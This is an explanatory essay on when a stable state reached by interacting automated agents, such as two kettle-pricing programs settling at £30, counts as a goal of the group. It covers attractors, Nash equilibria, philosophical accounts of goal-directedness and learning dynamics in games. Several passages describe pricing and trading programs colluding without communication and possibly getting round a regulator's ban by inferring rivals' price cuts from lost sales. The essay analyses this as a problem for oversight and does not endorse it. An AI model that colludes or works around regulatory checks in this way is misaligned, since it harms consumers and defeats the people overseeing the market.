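# When a stable state reached by interacting automated agents counts as a goal of the group

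## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An automated agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include pricing programs, trading programs and chatbots that send messages to other chatbots. When several such agents act on one another for long enough, their joint behaviour often settles into a stable pattern that no designer picked. Such patterns can be described using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, or the mathematics of dynamical systems, which deals with how things change over time. Even a good description leaves open whether the group pursues the pattern, roughly as a chess program pursues checkmate, or whether the pattern is only the point at which the agents' separate behaviour stops changing.

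Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, and each lets a program set its price. Every morning each program reads both prices and adjusts its shop's price to raise that shop's profit. Ordinary competition would bring the price down to about £22. After some months, though, both shops settle at £30 and stay there, although nobody wrote that figure into either program and the programs exchange no messages. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports simulated markets in which learning programs consistently arrive at prices above the competitive level without communicating. An official at the competition authority sees the shops' records and asks whether the programs "want" £30.

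Her expectations about what will happen when she tries to lower the price matter more than her choice of verb. On the equilibrium view, the agents' own rules and setting explain the £30, and nothing in the pair aims at it. If the £30 depended on each program responding to the other's cuts, barring each from reading the other shop's price makes the price fall and stay down. On the goal view, the pair adjusts its behaviour to reach £30, using new means when old ones fail. Her ban may then lower the price for only a few weeks, until each program starts treating a sudden drop in its own sales as a sign that the other shop has cut its price.

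She could not find out which view is right by forcing one shop's price down to £25 for a single day and then seeing whether it climbs back to £30, because that could happen under either view. Explaining why requires a few terms.

### States, attractors and basins

A *state* is a full description of the agents and their setting at one moment, and the *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes from one moment to the next. In the kettle market, the state includes the two prices and whatever each program has stored about past sales, because two mornings with identical prices and different stored numbers can lead to different prices the next day. An official who records only prices may therefore mistake a temporary pause in price changes for a stable state.

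A *fixed point* is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged. The market is at a fixed point when both programs post yesterday's prices again and change nothing in their memory. A fixed point can be fragile. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl stays where it is, but a slight push will make it roll off.

When the bowl is the right way up, the marble rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back there after a nudge. The bottom is now an *attractor*, a state or set of states that the dynamics approach from all nearby starting states and return to after small disturbances. The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the dynamics lead to a given attractor. For a marble set down gently, the basin of the bottom is everywhere inside the rim. A marble pushed over the rim ends up on the floor or in the next bowl. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors*, an entry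 in an online reference work on cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), gives the example of rain, which runs down to different lakes depending on where it falls. The kettle market might have one basin that leads to £30 and another that leads to £22, and then an accident in the first week could decide which price customers pay for years.

An attractor can be a repeating loop of states instead of a single state. Such a loop is called a *limit cycle*, and it is an attractor if it is stable. The usual example is the pendulum of a spring-driven clock, which settles into the same swing however you start it. Prices can also cycle. Suppose the programs undercut each other by a pound a day until they reach £22, then one jumps back to £30 and the other follows. That market has no resting price, but the cycle may be as stable as the marble in its bowl.

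Milnor's *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985) reports no agreement among mathematicians on the most useful definition of "attractor". One disputed point, which bears on markets, is whether an attractor must be stable. Most of the definitions he surveyed require some form of stability, typically that a system which starts near the attractor stays near it, but Milnor's does not. In one of his examples, a point moves round a circle, and each step takes the angle θ to θ + 1 − cos θ. The step is always forward and shrinks to nothing at θ = 0. A point just behind zero creeps up to it, while a point just ahead of zero drifts away, travels the whole way round and approaches from behind. Every point ends up at zero, but a tiny push forward from there sends it all the way round the circle again. Prices could behave similarly. A cut of one pound could set off a price war in which the kettle sells for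 £22 for a month before both shops climb back to £30. The definition of an attractor given above requires the system to return, but not by a short route. So a violent reaction to a small disturbance is not by itself a sign that the group is defending anything.

### Two meanings of "equilibrium"

Game theorists and dynamicists use the word "equilibrium" differently. Game theorists usually mean a *Nash equilibrium*, a choice of strategies from which no single agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. John Nash formalised the idea in 1950, as IEEE's *Nash equilibrium* recounts. Driving on the left is an example, because when everyone else keeps left, no driver does better by moving to the right. The definition covers only the agents' incentives at that point, not how they got there or whether they would return after a disturbance. Dynamicists mean a state that has stopped changing, whether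 or not some agent could do better by moving. The two conditions often hold together, which is why people confuse them, but either can hold without the other.

A game Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 has a Nash equilibrium that play does not settle into. In a simple version, two players each name a number from 1 to 3. The first player scores a point if the numbers match. The second scores a point if her number is one higher than his, with 1 counting as the number after 3. Any other pair scores nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random, giving each number a one-third chance. Every number then scores a third of a point on average, so neither player gains by switching. Suppose instead that the players learn by *fictitious play*, in which each always gives the best reply to the other's record so far. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles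 of learning in games*, show that play starting near the equilibrium spirals away from it and ends in a loop of six steps. In the version here, the loop is (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3), (3,1). At each step one player scores and the other would score by switching.

Players who began exactly at the random mix could stay there, so the equilibrium is a fixed point, but it is unstable because a small deviation would lead them away from it. On the loop, each player chases the other, and together they earn one point in every round, compared with two thirds of a point at the Nash equilibrium. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the pair had found a better arrangement and was keeping to it.

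Conversely, a state can persist without being a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each shop's program only copies whichever price, among those now in use, earned more yesterday. If both shops charge £30, there is no other price to copy, so the state never changes. Yet a shop that charged £29 would take most of the other's customers that day, so both charging £30 is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-day game. The replicator dynamic, biologists' standard model of selection, behaves the same way. A strategy's share grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its present share multiplied by its payoff minus the average payoff, so a share of zero stays at zero.

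Biggar and Papadimitriou add that under many learning rules, including the replicator dynamic, if play starts with every option having some chance of use and converges to a single point, that point must be a Nash equilibrium. So if play under such a rule settles at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, some option probably had no chance of use at the start.

Other kinds of learner can abandon an option too early, and Dou et al. (2025) describe a case among trading programs. Fully rational traders can collude by using a price trigger, which means that they all hold back until the asset's price strays far from the level they expect, and then the collusion breaks down. Dou et al. prove that no such collusive Nash equilibrium exists when there is a great deal of random trading or when prices track information closely. The programs still converge to a collusive steady state under those conditions.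 Dou et al. trace this to a self-confirming bias in learning. Roughly, a program that has stopped making a certain move gathers no new evidence about it, so it doesn't correct an estimate that was mistakenly low. An official would therefore have been wrong to infer from the lack of a collusive equilibrium that the programs weren't colluding, or from their collusion that it paid each of them to collude.

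Whether a price meets Nash's condition also depends on the game. In the one-day kettle market, £30 fails the condition. Over many days, if each program is ready to respond to a price cut by cutting its own price, undercutting may cost more than it brings in, and £30 may meet it.

### A member's goal, a shared goal, a group's goal

"The programs want £30" can mean several things, and the differences are easy to lose.

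The remark may be about one agent. Each program's objective is its own shop's profit, and £30 is at most a means to that. Or the remark may be about a goal that all the agents share. If one company owned both shops and set both programs to maximise the combined profit, both programs would have the same objective, and the group's goal would clearly come from it.

A group may also be said to have a goal that no member has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. One common design has two parts. The *actor* chooses an action, and the *critic* predicts the reward that the action will bring. The actor's objective is to get the highest prediction it can, and the critic's is to predict accurately. Neither has the objective of raising the reward. A critic meets its objective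 even when rewards are low, provided it predicts them correctly. But suppose one action brings a reward of 3 and another a reward of 8, and the critic has learned to predict roughly these values. The actor then takes the second action because its prediction is higher, and the pair behaves as if its goal were to raise the reward.

In the kettle market, each program's only objective is its own shop's profit. So if £30 is a goal there at all, it is a goal of this last sort. The fact that £30 suits both shops doesn't show that it is a goal, since a result can suit everybody without anything aiming at it. The fact that the members have goals doesn't show it either. Jørgensen and colleagues mention individually rational AI agents that use up a common resource under competitive pressure. Each agent has an objective, but the joint result serves none of them for long.

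### The equilibrium view and the goal view

Both views accept that the programs' rules cause everything that happens in the market. They disagree about whether anything further is worth saying.

The main argument for the equilibrium view is that it is simpler. If the official knows the two programs' rules and can calculate from them that prices will settle at £30, saying that the pair has an aim adds nothing to her forecast. The marble also supports the view. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that it reaches the bottom of the bowl from many directions and recovers from many deflections, yet nobody credits it with a goal. But the view helps her forecast the price only if she can do the calculation. When the rules consist of millions of learned numbers, "the rules explain it" may be true without helping someone who has to predict the price after the ban.

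On the goal view, a group can have a goal without a mind, a plan or a line of code that contains the target. The state can still be an attractor, and Heylighen (2022) argues in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* that a goal is an attractor that a system maintains away from equilibrium. Advocates of the view can also point out that people ordinarily talk about companies and countries as if they had goals, which is approximate but often predicts well. Jørgensen and colleagues build their standard on this idea, counting a group as a *collective agent* when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does.

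On the goal view, the goal has to rule something out. Jørgensen and colleagues note that anything can be described as an agent that maximises a constant quantity, but that description makes no predictions. Calling £30 the goal only after seeing that price is hardly better. The view gains some support if it predicts, before the ban, that the price will return by a route the programs had not used until then.

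To decide between the two, an observer first chooses a standard for what counts as a goal, then finds the state the agents actually converge to, which may be a repeating cycle. She checks what function, if any, that state optimises and whether any agent has that function as its objective. She measures the state's basin of attraction and tests for *equifinality*, meaning that the group reaches the same end state from different starting states or by different routes. Then she intervenes by moving the state once, changing a lasting condition, or removing a member or a route. Finally, she compares a model of several separate agents with a model of one collective agent and keeps the one that better predicted the group's responses.

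## What a stable state needs before it can be called a goal

A marble nudged from the bottom of a bowl rolls back, just as the kettle price might climb back after being pushed down. If the official wants to treat the market's recovery as evidence of a goal, she needs either a standard that distinguishes it from the marble's return or a reason to accept that the marble has a goal too.

Philosophers and engineers have looked for such a standard since the 1940s, when speed governors, thermostats and homing missiles made it natural to talk about machines having goals. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) discusses most of their proposals under Ernest Nagel's name, the *system-property theory*. On this theory, whether a system is directed at a goal depends on how its parts work now, whatever its designer intended. The theory's supporters also wanted to define goals without words such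 as "want" or "intend", because those words would only explain one kind of purpose by another. The theory suits the official, since nobody who wrote the two programs intended £30.

### Feedback, many paths and persistence

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, tied purposeful behaviour to *negative feedback*. A system with negative feedback uses information about the results of its behaviour to correct that behaviour, as a thermostat turns the heating off when the room gets too warm. Whether the marble has feedback depends on how strictly the word is defined. The marble's position on the slope affects the force on it, and that force changes its position, but nothing in the bowl senses the position and then acts on it. A definition that requires a separate sensing step would therefore exclude the marble. The pricing programs do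 sense prices, but they may have no measure of their distance from £30, whereas the thermostat measures how far the room is from the chosen temperature.

Under the feedback account, a system can have a goal without ever reaching it. According to Tugby, the 1943 paper allows for a machine that keeps overshooting its target and never recovers.

Richard Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) instead emphasized the variety of routes to an outcome. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. Many accounts add *persistence*, which means that the system compensates, within a certain range, for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. Tugby's example is a falcon, which will head for its prey from anywhere in a field and alter its flight if the prey moves.

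The marble has both plasticity and persistence. Bedau reports that Nagel, who defended the system-property theory, conceded that nearly every process that returns to an equilibrium has both properties, and that a term covering all such processes would distinguish nothing.

### The independence clause

Following Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), Nagel therefore added the condition that the variables governing the system be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. He set out this condition in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and defended it again in 1977.

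On Nagel's account, a stable state counts as a goal only if the thing being controlled and the thing that corrects it could vary independently. A marble in a bowl fails this condition, because its height up the side, together with gravity and the shape of the bowl, determines the force that pulls it back. The Watt governor on a steam engine meets it. The governor's weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which narrows the steam valve and slows the engine again. Nagel points out that if you unhitch the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. No law of nature links the two, so they match only because someone connected them.

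Bedau tries six readings of which variables have to be independent and finds fault with all of them. If any two independent variables are enough, the marble fails, but a pendulum hanging from a rubber band passes, because the local temperature changes the band's length and doesn't depend on gravity. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't help, since a steel bob swinging above a magnet has two. Requiring the restoring forces to work in coordination excludes the bob, but it also excludes a standard biological example, the kidneys and muscles that together keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water. These organs respond to the blood but not to each other.

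Requiring the response to be independent of the disturbance would exclude a working governor, whose response is useful because it matches the disturbance. After criticism from Andrew Woodfield, Nagel revised the clause to allow a match that the system itself brings about through the way its parts fit together. Bedau replies that the bowl does this too, because if it is shattered, nothing balances the push on the marble any longer. An engineer could have connected the governor backwards, so that it sped the engine up, but this doesn't distinguish the governor from the bowl, which could also be turned upside down so that the marble rolls off.

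The last reading requires that the causal link between disturbance and response not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum whose steel bob hangs on a rubber band above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the band. The link is now very indirect, but Bedau sees no reason to say that the pendulum has acquired a goal.

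Whichever way that argument goes, Nagel's revised clause excludes hardly any programs, though it was meant to exclude marbles. Code, rather than a law of nature, settles how one shop's program responds to the other's price. For example, the learning programs could be replaced with a fixed formula under which each shop charges £11 plus half of what the other charged the day before. If both start at £30, the next four days' prices are £26, £24, £23 and £22.50, and the distance from £22 keeps halving every day. The formula brings the shops to £22 from any pair of prices and brings them back after any push, so the system is plastic and persistent. Because somebody built the connection between push and response, the system also meets the revised clause at least as well as the governor does. Yet it is about as plain a case of an equilibrium as a market can offer.

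### The energy clause

Heylighen excludes the marble in a different way, by requiring that the attractor be *far from equilibrium*. Here "equilibrium" has a third meaning, from thermodynamics. A system far from equilibrium, such as a candle flame or a living cell, depends on a continuing flow of energy or matter and breaks down when the flow stops.

This account relies mainly on attractors. Many starting states lie in one basin, so the system reaches the same attractor from all of them, which is equifinality. The paths through the basin differ, which gives plasticity. If a disturbance leaves the state inside the basin, the same dynamics carry it back to the attractor, which is persistence. Heylighen also uses attractors to explain negative feedback and the concerted action of a system's parts.

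All of this applies to the marble, so only the energy clause excludes it. The marble loses energy to friction as it settles and then lies still with nothing flowing through it. Nagel excludes it because physical law ties its response to the disturbance. Under Heylighen's condition that tie doesn't matter, and the marble fails because it needs no supply of energy to stay where it is. The two clauses seem to give different results for the vortex in a draining bath, which Bedau mentions in a different context. The vortex needs a constant inflow of water and can form again after someone stirs it, so it seems to meet Heylighen's condition. But the laws of fluid flow govern its recovery as strictly as gravity governs the marble's, so Nagel's original clause would presumably exclude it.

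Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* that simulated systems cause the opposite difficulty. They study Lenia, a simulation on a grid of cells that each hold a value between 0 and 1. At every step, one fixed rule updates each cell's value based on its neighbours. Some starting patterns, which researchers call creatures, keep their shape as they travel across the grid. Cool and colleagues placed four creatures in ten environments with blind patches, regions that supply no information to the cells around them, and started each creature facing in each of 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the patches, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth died when it met a patch, meaning that its pattern disappeared.

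Lenia has no energy variable, so Heylighen's clause excludes its creatures whatever they do. Cool and colleagues report that his reason for the clause is that a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl doesn't fit our intuitive idea of goal-directedness. They object that the creatures meet many of the classic criteria, and that the clause could exclude any system whose relation to energy is unusual or hidden. They suggest instead grading systems on a continuum by the structure of their attractors and basins, which would put the ball and the creatures on the same scale.

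Their experiment doesn't establish that the creatures have goals. They say only that persisting as a recognisable pattern is "perhaps" the goal, and add that nothing guaranteed the creatures would turn away from a patch rather than towards it. Still, it is hard to see why the lack of an energy variable should settle whether simulated creatures have goals. The kettle market has a similar problem. If the system includes the computers, it uses electricity, but so does every running program, including the £11 formula. If the system is only the list of prices and stored numbers, it contains no energy. Either way, the clause has the same result for £22 as for £30.

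### Flint's optimizing system

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, counts the marble as an optimizing system and then asks how strong a case it is. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger basin of attraction, and still does so when perturbed. The system includes everything involved, so a house under construction forms one system with its builders. The definition doesn't require identifying which part does the optimizing. A tree, for example, grows towards its full size and regrows after losing a branch, though no part of it could count as the optimizer.

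The definition excludes some things that settle down or stay put. If you move one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so they have no target set that survives a perturbation. If you nudge a satellite, it stays in its new orbit instead of returning to the old one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle only when the water is already there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

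A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there, but a good enough robot with the job of getting the ball to the bottom will move it over. The system with the robot can recover from many more kinds of perturbation, and Flint concludes that optimization is a matter of degree. In the kettle market, a ban on reading the other shop's price would act as the barrier. If £30 is the target, a pair of programs that got back to £30 by inferring price cuts from lost sales would be a stronger optimizing system than a pair that stayed at £22 after the ban.

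Flint also considers whether a tiny change could give the system a new target and leave it just as robust. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball somewhere else, whereas no microscopic change will generally do that to a ball rolling downhill. He suggests that this property, *retargetability*, may point towards something like an agent. But software is too easy to retarget for this property to help the official. For example, changing the 11 in the pricing formula to 13 makes the shops settle just as reliably at £26.

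### Targets drawn around whatever happens

Target sets are also open to the mistake of naming £30 as the goal only after seeing it, because an observer can draw a target set around any outcome. The same is true of attractors, as a later section shows. *Defining optimization* compares this problem with the claim that any sequence of choices maximises some utility function, a numerical scale of how good outcomes are. The essay doesn't treat the objection as a serious threat, but it does hold that a good definition should make clear why it isn't one.

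Flint's definition rules out the billiard balls. An observer can draw a target around their final arrangement, but if she repeats the shot and moves one ball partway through, the balls will miss that target. The system has to reach the same target despite the perturbation, so she has to fix the target beforehand. The target must also be small compared with the range of starting points. Suppose that two shops end up within 50p of £30 from any starting prices between £10 and £50. The target covers £1 of a £40 range for each shop, so it covers one part in 1,600 of the possible starting pairs. A target of "somewhere between £10 and £50" would cover all of them, and the market would then resemble the bottle cap. Flint gives no figure for how small the target must be. He may not need one, since he grades systems by degree, but an official who has to decide whether to open a case does.

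The reply does not resolve the marble example. *Defining optimization* points out that most attempted definitions count any path into an attractor as optimization, although optimization interests people because it is surprising or impressive.

### Goals the system doesn't reach

A goal is easiest to identify when the system reaches it. Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. Nothing in its crouching shows whether it is after a mouse or a bird. A natural way to repair the system-property theory, which Tugby thinks gives it its best chance, is to ask what would have happened if a mouse had appeared. The cat would have chased and caught it. The official reasons the same way when she says that the price would return to £30 if she pushed it down.

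Tugby compares this repair with attempts to analyse *dispositions* (properties such as fragility) in terms of what a thing would do in given conditions. Those attempts ran into counterexamples, which also apply to goals.

A *fink* removes the property at the moment of the test. C. B. Martin described a live wire with a device that cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches it, so no current would flow. In Tugby's version, the cat's owner offers it salmon the moment the mouse appears. For the shops, a safety rule that resets a program's memory after any sudden price change would be a fink, because the official's push would destroy the tendency she wanted to test.

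An *antidote* blocks a property's effect without removing the property, as boron rods stop a pile of uranium from starting a chain reaction. A legal price cap of £25 would likewise stop the shops' price from returning to £30. A *mimicker* produces the effect without the property. A shop manager who likes £30 and types it in every Monday would make the price return as reliably as any goal of the pair would.

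The condition "provided that nothing gets in the way" is hard to make precise, because a complete list of the things that could get in the way may have no end. If an obstacle is simply whatever prevents the outcome, the claim becomes that the price will return to £30 unless something stops it, which is true of any price.

Tugby explores an alternative to this kind of analysis, without claiming to have proved that no such analysis can work. On this alternative, being directed at a goal is a real property, or *power*, of a system, and this property makes the statements about what the system would do true. The cat is after a mouse whether or not one comes. This saves the definition but gives the official no new way to detect the power, because she still has to learn about it from what the shops do when she disturbs them. She can now treat a return to £30 as a symptom of the power, as a fever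 is a symptom of an illness, and treat finks and mimickers as ordinary ways for a symptom to mislead. She can look for them by checking whether a program reset itself after her push, or whether a manager typed the price in.

### Benefits and inner representations

Bedau responds more radically to the failure of the independence clause. Some causal conditions do exclude the marble, but in his view they either admit more complicated equilibrium systems or exclude real goal-directed ones. He thinks the marble and the elaborate pendulums fail to be goal-directed at least partly because they lack value. The marble's return to the bottom of the bowl need not benefit anything. But if a creature's organ of balance consists of a marble-like body in a bowl-like one, or a person uses a marble and a bowl to check whether a table is steady, the marble belongs to a goal-directed system. It rolls exactly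 as before, but its behaviour now benefits the creature or the person. In Bedau's sense, something can benefit only if it has interests of its own, whatever anyone else thinks of it. He thinks a plant has such interests and a bath vortex does not, though both depend on water.

The account matches what most people would say about the marble, but the official can't test it by experiment. The marble moves the same way whether or not anyone benefits, so no push or ban could reveal the difference, and she would have to find out who gains. The shops' owners have interests and gain at £30, so the price could be part of their pursuit of profit. But it wouldn't be a goal of the pair of programs unless the pair has interests too. If a group of agents reliably used up a resource to everyone's loss, that outcome would presumably not count as the group's goal, however well the group resisted attempts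 to prevent it.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, asks whether statements about goals in biology are facts, products of bias or useful fictions. He gives three reasons to doubt that goal-directed processes form a natural class. First, the general biological literature seldom uses the term. Second, the supposed examples range from a tadpole's development to a salmon's journey to its home stream, and understanding how one works doesn't help explain the others. Third, psychologists have found that people tend, from an early age, to see purpose where there is none, and he suggests that this tendency may have shaped philosophers' lists of examples.

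He thinks talk of goals can be useful in research even when it isn't literally true. Evolutionary biologists, for example, may say that a female rat kills her malformed offspring because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. But he thinks the systems view has failed to explain when such talk is literally true. No version of it excludes the marble, picks out one goal for each process and also explains how a salmon can be heading for a stream that has dried up. If there is a fact about whether something has a goal, he expects to find it in the mechanism. The best candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour.

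The marble fails this standard because nothing in it or in the bowl represents the bottom. The official would have to look inside the programs for a stored state that stands for £30 and that the programs compare with the current price. Okasha's discussion of animals suggests why the official shouldn't rely on behaviour alone. Experiments show that *Portia* spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view when they make long detours to reach prey, even though they lose sight of the prey on the way and seem to plan the route. A pair of programs that gets round a ban might also be following a simple rule. But the standard is strict, because a goal that exists only in how the two programs interact might not be represented in either of them.

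### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a decision is directed at a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this function" predicts the decision well. The usual example is a mouse in a maze with cheese. If the cheese is removed, every path is equally good at getting cheese, so aimless wandering fits the hypothesis perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that a system can't be directed at an outcome it has no power to affect. But suppose a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Whether the mouse "affects" the outcome then depends on how the modeller describes the situation.

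Goals also come at different levels of detail. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, the shops' prices might fit the goal of "£30", "anything above £28" or "the highest price the other shop will match". All three can fit every price so far but imply different prices when the cost of a kettle goes up.

The difficulty grows when there are two mice and each has to allow for what the other will do. The modeller then needs game theory and must assume from the start whether the mice are cooperating or competing. For the kettle market, that would mean assuming what the official is trying to find out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and they recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

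Bedau had already rejected one version of the idea that goals depend on the observer, the view that a system has a goal when people take an interest in where it ends up. On that view, undiscovered organisms would have no goals, and someone who cared enough about a marble could give it one. These objections don't apply to Rajcic and Søgaard, whose argument is about the choice of model. A better reply to them is that this choice need not be arbitrary, because the official can check which of two models better predicts next month's prices under the ban. Her verdict still depends on which models she thought of, but she can be wrong about which of them predicts better.

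Here is what each account implies about a group of automated agents that reliably converges, as the two shops do, and what other facts are needed to apply it.

| Account | The marble | A group that reliably converges | Further fact needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow | Passes only on a loose reading of "feedback" | Has a goal if feedback steers it there | Whether any agent senses the distance from the state and corrects for it |
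| Braithwaite | Passes | Has a goal if it arrives by various routes | From how many starting points, and by which causal paths, it arrives |
| Sommerhoff and Nagel | Fails, because physical law fixes the response | Has a goal if it also compensates for disturbances; most software would meet the independence clause | What connects each disturbance to the response |
| Heylighen | Fails, because it needs no flow of energy | Has a goal if a flow of energy or matter maintains the state | What counts as part of the system, and what happens when the flow stops |
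| Flint | Passes, as a weak case | Is an optimizing system of some strength | How small the target set is, and which perturbations the group survives |
| Bedau | Fails, unless it benefits something | Convergence alone doesn't settle it | Who or what benefits, and whether the group has interests of its own |
| Okasha | Fails, because nothing represents the bottom | Convergence alone doesn't settle it | Whether an inner state represents the outcome and helps to bring it about |
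| Rajcic and Søgaard | Depends on the model | Has no goal independently of a model | Which formal model the observer uses, and how well it fits |

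## Finding out what the agents converge to in games

Whichever standard the official adopts, she has to know where the two programs end up before she can ask whether they aim to get there. One shortcut is to calculate the market's Nash equilibrium and assume that the programs reach it. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) recount the usual defence of this assumption, which is that players will get there eventually. If her programs never reach the equilibrium, she will be testing whether they return to a state they were never in.

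Whether players get there depends on the game and on how they learn. The replicator dynamic, the model of selection described earlier, also serves as a learning rule in which each player's probabilities change continuously. Let x be the probability of one option, u the payoff that option would bring against the opponent's present mix, and ū the player's average payoff. Then

dx/dt = x(u − ū)

The *multiplicative weights update*, a standard algorithm in machine learning, works in separate rounds. After each round, the player multiplies the probability of every option by exp(ηu), then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to one:

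new x = x·exp(ηu) / (the sum of x·exp(ηu) over all the player's options)

When the step size η is tiny, each round changes x by about ηx(u − ū), so the algorithm closely follows the replicator dynamic.

### Matching pennies

Two players each put down a penny, heads or tails up. The first wins £1 from the second if the pennies match and pays her £1 if they don't. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. If either chose one side more often, the other could exploit it.

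Let p be the first player's probability of heads and q the second's. On average, heads earns the first player 2q − 1 and tails earns him 1 − 2q. The replicator dynamic becomes

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

The value of p rises while q is above a half and falls while q is below it. The value of q falls while p is above a half and rises while p is below it. The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes, so play follows a closed loop. From p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, for example, it passes through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), then returns to its start and repeats. The equilibrium is a fixed point but not an attractor, because a push moves play onto another loop, where it stays.

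Multiplicative weights with a fixed step size moves away from the equilibrium. Each step is straight while the loop curves, so play lands slightly outside the loop. The natural measure of distance is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at fifty-fifty. With η = 0.1, a lap near the centre takes about 63 rounds, and each lap is about 37% wider than the one before. Eventually each player alternates between long stretches of almost all heads and almost all tails.

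The averages still approach fifty-fifty under both rules. In the replicator dynamic, the log odds of p change at the rate 2(2q − 1). These changes cancel out over a full lap, because p returns to where it started, so q averages exactly a half. Under multiplicative weights, the log odds don't return to their old value, but they grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average of q still approaches a half. Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, describe this convergence of averages as a classical result for *zero-sum games*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They distinguish it from day-to-day play, which typically repeats itself under the replicator dynamic and is often chaotic under multiplicative weights.

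The average of the players' choices can easily look like a target, even though the players might hardly ever use a mix close to it. Someone who recorded only how often each player chose heads would find a figure near 50% from almost any start. If she forced one player to choose heads for a hundred rounds, the long-run figure would drift back to 50%. A small target, a wide range of starting points and recovery from a disturbance are roughly what Flint's definition of an optimizing system requires.

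The kettle market could mislead the official in the same way. The price cycle described earlier falls from £30 to £22 a pound at a time and then jumps back. Its monthly average is close to £26 and stays there after she interferes for a few days. If £26 were the goal, the shops would presumably keep that price once they reached it, but in every cycle they cut it the next day.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

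The failure to converge in matching pennies might be due only to pairing that game with that learning rule. Some other rules, such as *optimistic mirror descent*, do converge to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games. Milionis and colleagues asked whether any rule could converge to one in every game.

The answer depends on what "converge" means. A state is *chain recurrent* if play that starts there can return to it with the help of jumps, however small the jumps have to be. Fixed points and loops qualify, and so do states that look like part of a loop only because of tiny rounding errors. In the long run, play approaches the chain recurrent states under any rule that is continuous, deterministic and without memory, so that the players' current mixed strategies fully determine what they do next. The rule may work in continuous time or in rounds. The theorem is that there is a game for which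 no such rule has a chain recurrent set identical to the game's set of Nash equilibria.

The game that proves it has three options for each player. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are Nash equilibria, all except row 1 with column 2, row 2 with column 1, and row 3 with column 3. Because many payoffs tie exactly, the players can also mix between neighbouring equilibria, and the whole set of equilibria forms a closed loop with six sides. If the equilibria were the only chain recurrent states, the loop would attract play from everywhere, and Milionis and colleagues show that it would then have to match the space of all possible mixes in a topological sense that counts holes. It doesn't match,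 because the loop has a hole and the space does not. So under any rule, some starting points lead elsewhere or players starting at some equilibrium move away from it.

Exact ties like these make a game *degenerate*, and almost no games are degenerate. Milionis and colleagues partly answer this objection by also considering approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the theorem extends to ε up to about 0.09. For a fixed small ε, it also holds for every game whose payoffs are close enough to those in the table, with or without ties.

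*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows how much the strong sense of convergence matters. The strong sense requires every Nash equilibrium to be a fixed point, and it requires some quantity that falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other. If play from every start only has to end at some Nash equilibrium, a suitable rule exists for every game, including the one in the table. Under that rule, play heads straight for an equilibrium picked in advance.

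Biggar and colleagues describe two families of rules that meet even the strong requirement in nondegenerate games, but a player following one would have to compute each step, which is probably hard. In one family, play moves straight toward an equilibrium, so the direction of a single step gives a line through that equilibrium. They prove that finding an equilibrium on a given line is computationally easy. A fast way to compute the step would therefore give a fast way to find Nash equilibria in general, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. They prove a similar result for the other family.

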